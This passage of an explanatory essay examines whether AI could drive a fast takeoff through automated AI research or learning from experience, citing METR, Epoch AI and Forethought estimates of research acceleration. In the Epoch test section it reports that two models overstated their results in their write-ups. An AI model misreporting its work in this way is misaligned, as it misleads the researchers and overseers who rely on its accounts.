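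The research group Epoch AI made other estimates, in which it measured effort by the number of researchers in each field. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs.

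Forethought raises these numbers to a best guess of roughly 1 to 4, because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training and measure the ability to do old tasks with less computing power more than the ability to do new ones. It then halves the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing.

The final range covers the whole table, so the second 32-fold gain could take anywhere from two weeks to 81 years. Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion fairly likely once AI can do all the research, but such a wide range can't support much confidence. *r* would also have to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability.

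### Research also needs experiments

The main objection is that AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a lab had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. Kaplan, who thinks better algorithms have driven most recent progress, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

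We can't settle this from the historical record, because research effort and computing power grew together. Each new generation of hardware may also have made new easy discoveries possible, about methods that work only in larger models. On fixed hardware, the easy discoveries might soon run out.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Millions of AI researchers could plan each experiment more carefully, catch errors before it began and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But if an idea's benefit appears only in a model that takes all of a company's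 chips to train, none of this would let the company test many such ideas at once.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on standardised chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. This is some evidence that software can improve a great deal without extra chips. But the contest is an easy case, because each test takes minutes and volunteers can borrow ideas from laboratories with far more computing power.

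Training time is another obstacle, because the most powerful models have taken months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Developers might also find improvements that don't require training a new model.

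*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes two months, there can be only six in a year, so capability stays finite however much each one improves on the last. A fast takeoff is still possible. If each of the six were ten times as capable as the one before, capability would rise a millionfold in the year.

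### What drives progress now?

Better algorithms currently seem to matter more than bigger training runs. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

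Ho and colleagues estimated the pace of this progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They combined results from many tests into a single scale of capability. As Epoch AI explains, a statistical analysis can then separate the gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. They found that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, twice the yearly factor that Genewein and colleagues used. At that rate, if a model took 6,000 chips to train one year, an equally capable one would take 1,000 the next.

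"Algorithmic progress" in such estimates covers nearly everything except computing power, including better training data, which can help a model learn more without any change to its learning algorithm. The estimates therefore don't show how much the algorithm itself improved. Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to pretraining than better methods had.

Learning by practice also accounts for a lot of recent progress. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. The advantage of o1 and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning and learning to reason at length.

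In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in reasoning models with public weights. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did among the best open models overall, so roughly half of the progress came after pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' private models.

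These gains are some evidence that an AI can go far by learning from experience. But most of that experience was practice a company had set up before release, and people kept improving both the problems and the training methods. Cursor's updates based on real use, the best-documented case of learning from deployment, changed most of its measures by only 2 or 3 percent.

OpenAI's model-loss figures are weaker evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than they first appear. Cotra and Denain date the change to February 2026, when the loss began to fall seven times faster. OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of that acceleration to automation, though it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

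The curve may also have bent simply because a delay at OpenAI ended. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it solved that problem, it could have applied the accumulated research and used its spare computing power in quick succession.

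The bend doesn't show up in every measure, either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend while general capability indexes did not. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text as they work, so predicting each token better doesn't necessarily make a model better at using many tokens to work through a problem.

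### How much of the research does AI do?

The most detailed evidence comes from an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and about 15 staff interviews. Zvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's capability index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

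According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. Users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

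Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of a doubled pace ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The tests mostly have clear answers, so scores may have risen faster than usefulness in messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

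A doubled pace of progress doesn't have to come from AI doing research, because a good new method can also speed up progress for a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning. People developed those methods.

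Even if METR is right, people still direct most of the work. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in over 90 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development but leads only 26 percent of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he summarised one of them by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

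Epoch AI tested that ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

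METR ran a similar test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to make training faster. Six models started from a record set in March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up under careful checking, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made training about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. People working on the contest need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent speedup. METR calculated how much one could spend on each model before people became better value, and the amounts ranged from nothing to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

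Both tests measure what AI does alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant. AI can therefore double a laboratory's pace and still be poor at inventing methods by itself. The ability to invent methods matters more for takeoff, because as long as people have to supply the important ideas, a million copies of the AI won't produce a million times as many.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. But in an interview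 published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

The October report is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but both could be true. In Forethought's example, research gets harder as it advances, so a laboratory needs more and more effort to keep the same pace. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort at Google DeepMind. Progress there would then be slower without AI, even though it is no faster than before.

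In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that popular forecasts exaggerate how much research AI can take over. These forecasts often extrapolate the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

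Other observers expect automation soon. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, but the results from Epoch AI and the speedrun suggest that it is harder.

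### Research first, then experience

The two explanations could describe successive stages of one takeoff. AIs doing AI research might invent the sample-efficient learner that human researchers haven't found, and that learner could then learn from the world. In its essay on data, Forethought expects this order. The algorithm Byrnes thinks is missing could be what the AIs discover.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI thinks such discoveries could come as suddenly as the company's results on open problems in mathematics did. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but Pachocki notes that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years. He writes that a similar rush of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as early as 2027. He doesn't claim that these advances would include a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people do.

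Even a partial success could matter a lot. In the earlier example, 20,000 copies that learned as inefficiently as today's models learn from text took two and a half years to master a job that a person learns in one year. If AI researchers made learning 100 times more efficient, the same copies would need about nine days. The better algorithm would help much less with year-long projects, because their results would still take a year to appear.

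Experience could also come first and speed up the research. AI research is itself a job that an AI could learn by doing. Infobae reports that Anthropic analysed more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. If such agents could keep and share the lessons of their experiments, they would become better researchers without any change to their learning algorithm. They might eventually learn enough to design a better algorithm. Learning in the world and AI research would then each explain part of the takeoff, and how much each explained would depend on how far the agents had improved before they changed the algorithm.

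### How to tell the explanations apart

The cleanest test would be to keep the learning algorithm and computing power fixed while a system continues to work and learn. If it kept getting better at a wide range of tasks, including ones that no copy of it had practised, experience would be driving the improvement. If it soon levelled off and improved again only when someone changed the training method, the algorithm would be limiting its progress.

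A developer could also test the old and new algorithms with both the old and the new experience. Suppose the old algorithm scores 40 with the old experience and 60 with the new, while the new algorithm scores 50 with the old experience and 80 with the new. Of the 40-point total gain, new experience alone adds 20 points and the new algorithm alone adds 10. The remaining 10 appear only when the system has both, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

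Outsiders would have to rely on less direct signs. If learning from the world were the main cause, an AI with more copies at work should improve faster than a rival with the same algorithm and fewer copies. It should improve soonest in jobs whose results come quickly, such as customer support, and much later in jobs like architecture. Progress should also slow if customers stopped sharing their data.

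If AI research were the main cause, models should improve before customers use them, and in many fields at once. METR's investigation provides some evidence of this. The recent acceleration at Anthropic depended partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Those models had no customers, so learning from their own customers can't explain their scores, though records from earlier models may have helped.

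Chips could provide another test, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers. After a company moves a large share of its chips from research to serving customers, its progress should slow down if research drives it and speed up if deployment does.
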